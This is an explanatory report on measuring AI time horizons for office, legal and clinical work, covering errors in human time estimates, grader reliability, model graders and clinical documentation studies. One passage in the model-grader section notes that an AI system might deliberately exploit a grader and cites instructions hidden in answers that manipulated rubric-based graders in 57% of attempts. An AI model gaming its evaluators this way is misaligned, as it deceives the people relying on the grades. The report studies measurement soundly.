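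In finance, the estimates for some types of spreadsheet were further off than the averages. Krumdick and colleagues estimated 13 to 16 hours for a three-statement model, which links a company's income, balance sheet and cash flow, but the two they timed took 35 hours each. They estimated 10 to 12 hours for a lender's model, and the two they timed took 6.5 and 7.5 hours. The estimates also greatly understated how much the five types of spreadsheet differed in length. The midpoints of the estimates ranged from 9 to 14.5 hours, while the average measured times ranged from 7 to 35.

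*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared predicted and actual times for short tasks that people did without AI. The two did not differ significantly overall, but people overestimated how long the easy versions would take. Estimates for short software fixes were too low, so no single correction factor would work for all estimates.

SWE-bench Verified also shows how errors that vary with task length can distort a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 70 days on this benchmark, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. They suspect this is partly because the time estimates for easy fixes were too low. Weak models mostly succeed on easy tasks, so low estimates shorten their horizons and make later progress look faster. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of less than a minute on SWE-bench Verified but more than six minutes on METR's tasks, while the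 stronger o1 had 51 and 39 minutes.

Estimates can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. The HCAST contributor reports that METR's data listed the easy version of their task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Nobody had completed the task in a timed trial, so METR relied mainly on hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the reported hours were higher, although the contributor says they were honest.

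When the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the tasks whose lengths were estimated, the overall trend hardly changed. One likely reason is that AI models at the time failed most of those tasks, so their exact lengths made little difference. Current models complete many long tasks, and METR warned in its January note that most of the longer tasks have no measured times. If the estimates for those tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

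METR replies that its task lengths cover a range of roughly 10,000 to 1, so even an error that varies with task length would not affect the doubling time much. That range contains about 13 doublings, and an error of a factor of two between its ends is equal to one doubling. The same error would distort the scale much more for the office work in *FrontierFinance*, where measured times run from 6.5 to 35 hours, or fewer than two and a half doublings.

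### Billing records and activity logs

Law firms and hospitals already have large numbers of recorded times, and using them would save researchers the cost of new trials. But a law firm's billing records show what it charged for, and a partner may reduce a bill before it reaches the client. Lawyers also commonly bill in six-minute units, may fill in their hours from memory, and can put a phone call, some research and a draft under one entry. Billing records therefore give a rough idea of how long a whole matter took, but are a poor guide to the time spent on a single document.

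Activity logs, such as the record of when a doctor opened and closed a note, avoid errors of memory. But they include interruptions while a file is open and miss time spent thinking about a case away from the screen. Recordings are more informative, as METR's review of its 50 attempts showed, but someone has to watch them, and they raise confidentiality problems.

Neither kind of record shows how good the work had to be. Both also increasingly include time people spent working with AI, so they may understate how long the work would take without it. METR had a related problem with RE-Bench, whose participants could use AI tools and may have scored higher as a result.

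*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a way to estimate human completion times without timing people. It estimates each task's difficulty from which AI models pass it, then converts difficulty into human time with a formula fitted to METR's software tasks. The method has produced times for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work that includes many office tasks. These times cannot help show whether longer office tasks are harder for AI, because the method assigns longer times to tasks that are harder for AI.

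### Newcomers and established workers

The times in METR's suite are roughly those of a capable newcomer. To compare these with an established worker's times, Kwa and colleagues took real problems from one of METR's codebases. They recorded how long the maintainers, who knew the code well, took to fix them, and asked outside contractors to fix some of the same problems. The maintainers also graded the results. A score of 0.75 or more meant that they could accept the fix without further changes.

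| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 76 minutes | 1.0 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 64 minutes | 1.0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 88 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The smallest ratio, for issue 8, probably understates the gap because the contractor's fix still needed changes. The issue's description was only a title and one sentence, so fixing it depended heavily on knowing the code.

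The AI models' success rates fit the contractors' completion times better than the maintainers'. Issue 11 required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer could do this in under five minutes, but the models never fully completed it in about 30 attempts. The contractors often did not know the tools, while the models did but had trouble with the codebase as a whole.

If a similar gap exists in medicine or law, a horizon will depend heavily on whose time researchers use. A system with a two-hour horizon based on newcomers' times would have a horizon of 7 to 24 minutes based on the times of people who already know the patient or client. That 5- to 18-fold difference equals nine to seventeen months of progress if horizons double every four months. Billing records and activity logs mostly come from established workers, so horizons based on them could be much shorter than METR's even if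 the AI were equally capable.

The gap could also affect doubling times. The extra time in METR's comparison was similar for every problem, between 64 and 93 minutes, which suggests that the contractors may have needed a fixed amount of time to learn the codebase. If that time is always 80 minutes, a system whose horizon doubles from 85 to 170 minutes in newcomers' time goes from 5 to 90 minutes in established workers' time, which is more than four doublings. Four problems from one codebase are far too few to establish that the extra time is fixed, but they show that a single conversion factor may not work.

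Skill makes people faster, while missing context slows them down. Kwa and colleagues think the people they timed were much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the recorded times. In its January note, METR adds that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still. If a hospital trial used senior specialists from elsewhere, they would be highly skilled but know little about the patients, and the two effects would be hard to separate.

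Some context cannot be acquired during the task. Epoch AI, a research organisation, published an essay on why AI had not automated tasks that take people ten minutes or an hour when AI's measured horizon was already about an hour. Email is one of the essay's main examples. A model can write a fluent reply to a job offer in seconds, but it does not know whether the recipient wants the job or what was said in an earlier conversation. A newcomer with unlimited time would not know either, so the task has no completion time for that person.

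Researchers can include the missing facts in the task, but they then measure an easier task than the one in the workplace. Kwa and colleagues suggest that an AI system with a one-month horizon might learn context on the job, as new employees do. It would still need access to the conversations in which people share that context. Epoch AI points out that recording them would raise privacy and security problems and require changes in social norms.

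### Long tasks that are not hard

Some tasks take people a long time only because people read slowly. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 670 hours to search ten million words for one sentence. Epoch AI notes that models can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. Counting such searches as long tasks would give AI a very long time horizon without showing that it could do a week of connected work.

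METR does not count these searches as long tasks because it requires a task to be coherent, and a hundred people could each search part of the text. Likewise, a pile of twenty unrelated letters is one short task repeated twenty times. A long contract is different if a definition on page 3 changes the meaning of a clause on page 300, because the same person has to understand both. Many reviews of legal or medical files contain both kinds of reading, so their total length is a poor measure of their difficulty.

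Even coherent tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty between fields, such as mathematics and computer use. Epoch AI cites a calculation by its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu that computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days if researchers had used chess as the test, but acknowledges that the conversion from chess ratings to time is speculative. At the other extreme, METR's January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

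Epoch AI's other explanation for the lack of automation is reliability. Many jobs need a success rate well above 50%, and extending METR's curve to 99% would reduce a one-hour horizon to less than a minute. METR agrees that a 50% horizon does not show which tasks people can safely delegate, but it argues in its note that nobody can measure a 99% horizon with the existing tasks. That measurement would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length and almost no marking errors.

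The most direct challenge to using time as a measure of difficulty comes from OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a set of roughly 1,400 freelance jobs that paid more than $1 million in total. Models' success on these jobs does not correlate with price, even though pay should rise with the hours a job takes and models should therefore fail more often on expensive jobs. METR acknowledges in its note that the reason is still unknown and that time horizons do not suit every collection of tasks.

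Price may be a poor substitute for time, since a client might pay more because a job is urgent or because few freelancers want it. It is also possible that the expensive jobs did take longer and that length does not predict AI success on this kind of work. The first explanation would not undermine METR's method, but if the second is right, a time horizon cannot describe these jobs. Timing freelancers on a sample of the jobs would help to decide between the two.

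## How is success judged when no program can check the answer?

A program can check whether an AI system has succeeded at a software task, but a person or another AI model has to judge a legal memo or a clinical note. The time horizon measured on the same work can be minutes or hours, depending on how they judge it.

### Four ways to judge

| Method | How it works | What 50% means |
|---|---|---|
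| Rubric | A grader scores the work against a list of criteria that experts wrote | Half the attempts reach the pass mark, the score that counts as a success |
| Blind comparison | A judge picks the better of two pieces of work without knowing which is the AI's | The AI's work wins as often as the expert's |
| Acceptance | The person who would use the work accepts it or sends it back | The user accepts half the attempts |
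| Model grader | A language model replaces the human judge in any of the other methods | The same as in that method, apart from the grader's own errors |

A rubric produces a score, but a success curve requires each attempt to be marked as a pass or a fail. HealthBench, for example, scores medical conversations against criteria that doctors wrote. An average score can't be used as a success rate, because a model whose memos all score 50% may never write a usable one.

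Some of METR's software tasks also produce scores, and Kwa and colleagues gave each of these a pass mark that represents human performance. For the HCAST tasks, the pass mark was the target score that the timed engineers were trying to reach, so the human times and the AI's successes are based on the same standard.

Acceptance is the closest of these methods to what an employer cares about, but it depends on how much correction the user is willing to do. A lawyer may accept a draft that needs half an hour of editing on a free afternoon and send the same draft back on a busy day. Acceptance also depends on whether the AI can revise its work in response to comments, as a junior colleague would.

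### A 50% win rate means parity

Suppose a judge compares an AI's memo with an expert's. For simplicity, assume that every memo is either good or bad. The judge always prefers a good memo to a bad one and picks at random when both are good or both are bad. If the AI writes a good memo with probability S and the expert with probability H, the AI's win rate is

W = 1/2 + (S − H)/2

The AI wins half the comparisons whenever its success rate equals the expert's, whatever that rate is. If both write good memos 90% of the time on one-hour tasks and 30% of the time on eight-hour tasks, the win rate is 50% at both lengths, even though the AI's success rate has fallen by 60 percentage points. Experts do fail at long tasks; only about half of the human attempts at METR's longer tasks succeeded.

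If the expert always succeeds, an AI that completes half the tasks wins 25% of the comparisons. To win 50%, it would have to succeed every time. A horizon based on win rates is therefore the task length at which the AI matches the expert. This can be much longer or shorter than the length at which the AI completes half its tasks.

An 80% horizon changes even more. In this simple model, the AI wins 80% of comparisons only if its success rate is 60 percentage points above the expert's, which is impossible when the expert succeeds more than 40% of the time. Real memos differ by degrees, so an AI whose memos are always slightly clearer could win every comparison without producing more usable memos than the expert. Researchers could measure both by asking judges which memo is better and whether each is good enough to use.

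### How strict the pass mark is

A rubric's pass mark can affect the horizon more than the AI's ability does. If a rubric has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, its average score is 95%, but it meets all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). To meet all 20 half the time, it would have to meet each one 96.6% of the time.

Relaxing the pass mark slightly makes an enormous difference. If the tasks take a person one hour and the success curve has a slope of b = 0.6, as for METR's recent models, the same memos give these horizons:

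| Pass mark | Memos that pass | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 criteria | 36% | 23 minutes |
| At least 19 | 74% | 5.5 hours |
| At least 18 | 92% | 65 hours |

Criteria are not really independent, because a model that misunderstands a contract will fail several at once. For the same average score, a model will therefore write more flawless memos and more very poor ones than the table implies.

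The pass mark can even determine whether longer tasks are harder. Suppose a task twice as long has 40 criteria instead of 20, and the model still meets each one 95% of the time. Its chance of meeting them all falls from 36% to 13%. But if the pass mark is 90% of the criteria, its success rate rises from 92% to 95%, so the model has a time horizon only under the stricter rule. The rate rises because the share of criteria met varies less around its average when the list is longer.

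Treating all criteria alike also hides serious mistakes. A clinical note can meet 19 of 20 criteria and still omit the patient's allergy to penicillin. Experts could avoid this by naming the criteria that all acceptable work must meet and setting a lower pass mark for the rest.

### Software tests compared with human review

In software, researchers can check the same work with both a program and a human reviewer. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this with 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The maintainers, who look after the projects' code, had taken 20 minutes to four hours on each task, and 1.3 hours on average. An AI agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs, plus or minus 19 points. That fits the model's 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's own tasks.

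METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions for five kinds of fault: code that did not do its job, too few tests, missing documentation, formatting errors and other problems with code quality. Any one was enough to make a submission unacceptable. Every submission had at least three, so none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three lacked proper documentation.

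METR could not fit a success curve because the agent never succeeded. Its true success rate could still be above zero, since an agent that succeeds 18% of the time would fail 15 times in a row about one time in twenty. METR staff estimated that the four submissions that passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on a typical task. The agent might therefore have saved a maintainer time even though it did not fully complete any task.

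The staff were not maintainers of these projects, which have unusually strict standards. METR also used a basic agent and thought more detailed instructions might prevent some of the faults.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR counted patches that failed the automated tests as failures. This was reasonable because, in a small check of such patches, the tests had wrongly rejected a valid one for only one of 27 tasks.

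Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which puts the human patches at 100%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rates, and about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some of the rejected patches had bugs or broke other code, and others did not meet the project's quality standards.

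METR also tried a lower pass mark, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. Scores were still only about half as high as with the tests.

The study's appendix converts both sets of results into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
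| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR considers the large gap between the columns its most robust finding about horizons. The individual figures are less reliable because most SWE-bench Verified tasks are similar in length, so the fit has to extrapolate. The study also ended with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and did not let the models revise their patches after comments.

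The study provides good evidence that horizons were shorter when maintainers judged the work, but almost none about how fast those horizons were growing. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test pass rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The confidence interval for the difference in doubling time ran from 158 months shorter under the tests to two months longer.

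### How often experts agree

The maintainers accepted 68% of patches already in use, which shows how much judgement varies even in software, where reviewers share written standards. Lawyers disagree at a similar rate. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge answers to 30 legal tasks, both with rubrics and in blind comparisons. When two answers were meant to differ in quality, a lawyer's preference matched the majority of the other lawyers 66% of the time. The lawyers usually saw different versions of the answers, which may explain some of the disagreement.

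Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers and was told to make each one excellent, good or intermediate. The lawyers preferred the answer that was meant to be better in 67% of comparisons, but their rubric scores put the two answers in the intended order only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 minutes for a rubric score. Combining many comparisons recovered the intended order of the three levels almost perfectly.

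Length explains part of this success. The better answers were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which answer was longer. They estimated that about two thirds of the original above-chance preference for better answers was associated with length. A thorough legal answer often has to be longer, so this does not mean that two thirds of the preference was bias.

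*SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, criticises the comparison with rubrics. The instructions to Claude raised or lowered every aspect of quality together, but real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences. Also, nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons are good at ranking work whose overall quality differs, but not whether they are better than rubrics at deciding if a given memo is good enough.

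Experts' ratings can differ by more than the effect researchers want to measure. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), a small study of lung-cancer research, two experts rated analyses that AI wrote with and without additional instructions. Their ratings of the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average, while the instructions improved the ratings by 0.39 points.

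### Model graders

Model graders are cheap enough to mark thousands of attempts, but agreement figures often make them look better than they are. Two graders who each pass 80% of the work at random will agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the graders agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is zero for chance agreement and one for perfect agreement.

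*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as graders. On MT-Bench, where people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers, 85% agreement with those people corresponded to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.48. The 85% excludes pairs that people had called a tie. The same graders could do much better on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is correct. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.875 there and 0.489 on MT-Bench.

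Other studies also find that model graders do best with specific, factual criteria:

- For 4,052 criteria applied to financial reports in *FinResearchBench II* (2026), models agreed with financial analysts 85% of the time, slightly more often than the analysts agreed with each other (81%).
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models with three people on the same answers to cultural questions. On an objective rubric, the agreement between models and people was 88% as strong as that between people. On two subjective rubrics, it was only 58% and 66% as strong.
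- On professional work in *GDPval* (2025), a model grader agreed with experts in 66% of blind comparisons, and experts agreed with each other in 71%.

Model graders can be too strict or too lenient. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three models almost always agreed when experts said a research plan failed a criterion, but were stricter than the experts overall. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), by contrast, more answers reached the same pass mark on a model's scores than on the reference scores.

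A grader can also be very consistent and still biased. Norman and colleagues showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each pair of answers in both orders. It gave nearly the same verdicts when it repeated the test, but it chose the answer in one position about 62% of the time, while an unbiased grader would have chosen each position half the time. Stronger models generally have less of this bias. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order changed 32% of a small model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the strongest models' verdicts.

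Studies disagree about whether model graders favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and preference in any of their 21 graders. But in *When the Judge Changes*, adding harmless padding to answers changed about 13% of the strongest graders' verdicts and 55% of the weakest grader's. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of the five graders preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five usually preferred the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. Fluency is harder to test than length because it is harder to separate from quality. A grader that mistakes polished writing for correct reasoning would also accept too much bad work.

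Using several model graders helps only if they make different mistakes. If three independent graders are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict would be right 90% of the time, but if they all made identical mistakes, it would be right only 80% of the time. *When the Judge Changes* found that shared errors greatly limit the benefit of majority votes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared pairs of criticisms that two reviewers made of the same scientific paper. About 20% of the pairs were similar when both reviewers were AIs, compared with 5% to 8% when at least one was human.

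Agreement between model graders can be misleading. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made the models agree more with each other but not with people. An AI system might also deliberately exploit a grader. *SoK* cites experiments in which instructions hidden in an answer manipulated rubric-based model graders in 57% of attempts.

### How grading errors change the horizon

Let a be the share of bad work that a grader accepts and r the share of good work that it rejects. An attempt at a task of length t is good with probability S(t), in which case it passes with probability 1 − r. It is bad with probability 1 − S(t), in which case it passes with probability a. The observed success rate is therefore

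O(t) = (1 − r) × S(t) + a × (1 − S(t)) = a + (1 − a − r) × S(t)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relationship to correct model graders' scores. This relationship is the guessing correction from the mathematics benchmarks, with an added term for good work that the grader rejects.

The observed success rate can never fall below a, even on impossible tasks, or rise above 1 − r, even on trivial ones. Errors therefore make the AI look better on long tasks and worse on short ones. If h is the true 50% horizon and b the slope, the length at which the observed success rate equals p is

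t = h × ((1 − r − p)/(p − a))^(1/b)

Suppose a grader accepts 20% of bad work and rejects 10% of good work, and b is 0.6. For the 50% horizon, the fraction is 0.4/0.3, and raising it to the power 1/0.6 gives 1.6, so the observed horizon is 1.6 times the true one. For the 80% horizon, the fraction is 0.1/0.6, compared with 0.2/0.8 for a perfect grader, so the observed horizon is about half the true one.

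For an AI system with a true 50% horizon of four hours, different graders would give these results:

| Bad work accepted (a) | Good work rejected (r) | Observed 50% horizon | Observed 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4 hours | 24 minutes |
| 10% | 10% | 4 hours | 9 minutes |
| 20% | 10% | 6 hours 28 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 30% | 10% | 12 hours 42 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 20% | 2 hours 29 minutes | None |

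The two kinds of error cancel out at 50% when they are equally common, but not at 80%. If the grader rejects 20% or more of good work, the observed success rate never rises above 80%, so there is no 80% horizon to observe. The table shows where the observed success rate crosses 50% or 80%. Fitting METR's usual curve would give somewhat different values because the observed curve levels off at both ends.

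Error rates of this size are realistic. If two graders agree 71% of the time, and their errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, each is wrong about 18% of the time. At that rate, an 80% horizon would be almost impossible to observe even with expert graders.

Programs that check answers make errors too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in open-source projects can be too strict, because developers write them to check one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. But programs can be far more consistent than people. When METR tried capping its software success curves to allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, it set the cap at 99.5%.

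The maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches, so the acceptance rate had a ceiling of about 68%. METR adjusts for this by dividing by 0.68, which is correct if maintainers never accept a bad patch, because the observed rate is then 0.68 × S(t). METR describes this adjustment for acceptance rates but does not mention it for the time horizons. If the horizons are unadjusted, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 8 minutes would correspond to a true one of 22 minutes with b = 1, or 44 minutes with b = 0.6. Inconsistent reviewing could then explain much of the difference between the 8 minutes and the 50 minutes measured with tests. It would not explain the 24-point gap in acceptance rates, which remained after the adjustment.

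### How grading errors change the doubling time

If a, r and b are the same for every model and task length, grading errors multiply every horizon by the same number, so they don't change the doubling time. Constant errors in human completion times don't change it either.

This rule can fail if the slope of the success curve changes. When newer models have shallower curves, the same errors change their horizons by a larger factor. But when a and r are equal, the 50% horizon is correct for any slope.

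Grading errors may also change as models write more fluently. Suppose the true horizon doubles every four months, while the share of bad work that graders accept rises from 10% to 30% over a year. With r = 0.1 and b = 0.6, the observed horizon is accurate at the start of the year and 3.2 times too long at the end. This adds about 1.7 apparent doublings to the three real ones, so the horizon appears to double every 2.6 months.

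Task length can have a similar effect because errors are harder to find in a long report. Suppose graders accept 10% of bad work on one-hour tasks but 30% on eight-hour tasks, again with r = 0.1 and b = 0.6. A model with a true horizon of one hour will have an observed horizon of one hour, but a model with a true horizon of 2.5 hours will have an observed horizon of eight hours. If the second model came out a year after the first, the horizon will appear to have doubled every four months when it actually doubled every nine.

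Growth can also look slower than it is. A long report gives a strict grader more chances to find a fault, so the share of good reports that graders reject may rise with length. If graders reject more than half of good reports beyond a certain length, no AI system can have an observed 50% horizon above that length, however capable it is.

METR's results suggest that grading errors differ between models. GPT-5's horizon was about 20 times as long when judged by tests as when judged by maintainers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was only twice as long, although both ratios are rough. Evidence on model graders is weaker. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a model grader using a scale from 1 to 5 scored work produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than human raters did, and work produced with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The gap between those two figures could have been due to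 chance.

### Correcting for grading errors

If researchers know a and r, they can recover the true success rate from the observed one:

S = (O − a)/(1 − a − r)

Estimating a and r requires experts to mark some of the same work as the grader. Lee and colleagues calculate how much expert marking this takes. In one example, a grader accepts 30% of bad work and rejects 10% of good work, and the observed success rate is 30%. The corrected success rate is zero, because the grader would pass 30% of the work even if all of it were bad. Narrowing the confidence interval to ten percentage points would take about 200 expert-marked examples, even if the model grader marked an unlimited number.

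The correction assumes that experts can agree on which work is good. If they can't, a and r depend on which experts researchers ask, and the corrected figure reflects those experts' standards.

Reusing the same error rates for a new model is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that this can greatly amplify bias when 1 − a − r is small, because the correction divides by that number. A 10-point error in the observed success rate becomes a 14-point error after correction if the number is 0.7, and a 33-point error if it is 0.3. To measure a doubling time, researchers would therefore need experts to recheck the grader for each new model at several task lengths. With 200 examples at each of five lengths, experts would have to mark about 1,000 pieces of work for every new model.

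## What can be measured in clinical documentation?

No published study appears to have estimated a time horizon for clinical documentation or any other part of medicine. An estimate needs human completion times and AI success rates. Hospital record systems log how long doctors spend writing, and in some studies doctors have rated documents without knowing whether a colleague or an AI wrote them. These sources seem to provide both measurements, but mostly for different documents.

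Medicine would need its own set of timed tasks, because horizons differ between fields, as Kwa and colleagues expected.

### How long doctors spend on documents

The best records are for visit notes. *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* describes a typical method: the clock runs from the first keystroke until the doctor saves the note, and stops after 60 seconds without activity. Average times are short:

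| Work | Human time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Notes for an outpatient visit | About 5 minutes | *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* |
| Documentation for an emergency visit | 4 minutes 14 seconds | *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* |
| All documentation in 8 hours of scheduled appointments | 2.3 hours | *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* |

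The last figure is an average for doctors across the United States. A doctor who saw 20 patients in those eight hours would spend about seven minutes on documentation for each.

These times are probably too low, because activity logs miss work away from the screen. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* points out that some figures for emergency physicians also include senior doctors who only had to sign off a junior colleague's note.

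Times for other documents are harder to find. The national figures are grouped by function, such as documentation, chart review and orders, so they don't show how long a referral letter takes. Emergency doctors spend about a minute per visit reading the patient's record, according to *Benchmarking Emergency Physician EHR Time per Encounter*, but summarising a long chart would take much longer. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, intended to time discharge summaries, which describe a patient's hospital stay for the next doctor, but the hospital's record system could not yet supply the times.

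Visit notes take a person 2 to 30 minutes to write, and Nguyen and Fithian found that within this range, longer software tasks were hardly any harder for AI. The same may not be true in medicine, but a study of visit notes alone could easily find no relationship between writing time and AI success. Such a study would also need much longer documents, such as a summary of a six-month hospital stay.

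### Facts a program can check

A program can compare a drug dose, a date or a diagnostic code with the patient's record. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicianBench*, built 100 tasks around this kind of check. They started from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and gave AI agents access to a test version of a hospital record system. The agents had to search the patient's record, decide what to do, place orders and write a note. Each task has several checkpoints, 670 in all, with three kinds of marking:

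- Code confirms that the agent placed the right order, such as a prescription with the correct drug, dose and frequency.
- For some values in the agent's note, code calculates the correct answer from the record and a language model finds the agent's answer in the text.
- A model grader marks clinical reasoning and documentation against a rubric.

The third kind is necessary because a note can be bad even if every fact in it is correct. It might list forty blood results accurately without drawing attention to the one that should change the treatment. The writer also has to judge which old diagnoses are still relevant and how strongly to word a warning, and no program can determine whether those judgements are right.

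OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 32%. These two models rarely reached a wrong conclusion. More often, they left out a detail such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. They also sometimes recommended the right action in the note but never placed the order. A grader who read only the note would have missed this error.

GPT-5.5 completed 28% of the tasks on all three attempts and 57% on at least one. If every task had been equally hard, a model with a 46% success rate would have completed 10% on all three attempts and 85% on at least one. As in software, a model's success therefore depends heavily on features of the individual task.

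These success rates can't be turned into a time horizon without knowing how long doctors take on the tasks. Liu and colleagues describe task length by how many times an agent uses a tool, but that number depends on the agent. On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 used tools 42 times on average and Claude Opus 4.7 used them 16 times.

### Blind ratings of discharge summaries

Mehri and colleagues compared 292 discharge summaries by doctors at a Dutch hospital with ones that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote for the same stays. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing which summary was the AI's. They scored completeness, correctness and conciseness from 1 to 5, and said whether they would trust each summary in routine care.

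The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both. The AI's summaries were less complete but more concise, averaging 124 words compared with the doctors' 204. The ratings of trust showed a larger difference:

| | Both raters trusted it | One rater trusted it | Neither trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' summaries | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| AI summaries | 85.3% | 11.6% | 3.1% |

The raters often disagreed about which AI summaries to distrust, although their total scores for those summaries appeared to agree closely. Agreement on total scores was 0.87 on Gwet's AC2, a measure suited to ratings that cluster at one end of the scale. Cohen's kappa for trust, calculated from the published counts, is only about 0.28. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all verdicts are the same, so the actual level of agreement is probably somewhere between what the two figures suggest. A success rate based on trust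 would still depend considerably on who did the rating.

The raters reported no invented facts, but they could not see the patients' records, so they had almost no way to spot a plausible invented detail or an omission that the summary didn't hint at. Even so, 20 of the AI summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Half of these lacked part of the clinical course, and nearly half lacked part of the plan for the patient's care. Mehri and colleagues left out six cases in which the AI failed to produce a summary. These would count as failures in a time horizon, and including them lowers the share of summaries that both raters trusted from 85.3% to 83.6%.

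Studies of other documents also suggest that omissions are a bigger problem than inventions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. Most of the feedback was positive, and the inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than invented facts. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined 100 emergency visits and found both kinds of error in summaries by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The errors had little potential for harm on average, though both models are now very old.

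### Randomised trials of AI scribes

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the visit note, which the doctor then reviews. Two randomised trials measured how much time this saves.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to a control group without one. Over two months, time spent on notes fell by 9.5% more with Nabla than in the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). With DAX, the difference was 1.7% and could easily have been chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. If all of Nabla's time saving came from those visits, it cut the time spent on notes for each by roughly a third. Doctors in both scribe groups reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

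The other trial gave a scribe made by the company Abridge to 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and randomised when each started using it. They spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less a day on notes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. This result barely changed when Afshar and Baumann (2026) removed extreme values in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, but the apparent half-hour reduction in work outside working hours shrank to about 11 minutes (0.19 hours) and was no longer statistically significant.

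This trial also compared the diagnostic codes used for billing with the content of the notes. On a scale from 0 to 10, with professional coders setting the standard, the codes scored 6.87 for AI notes and 5.94 for human-written notes. The evidence on the notes' overall quality is weaker because a model appears to have graded them. Average scores ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5 across the criteria.

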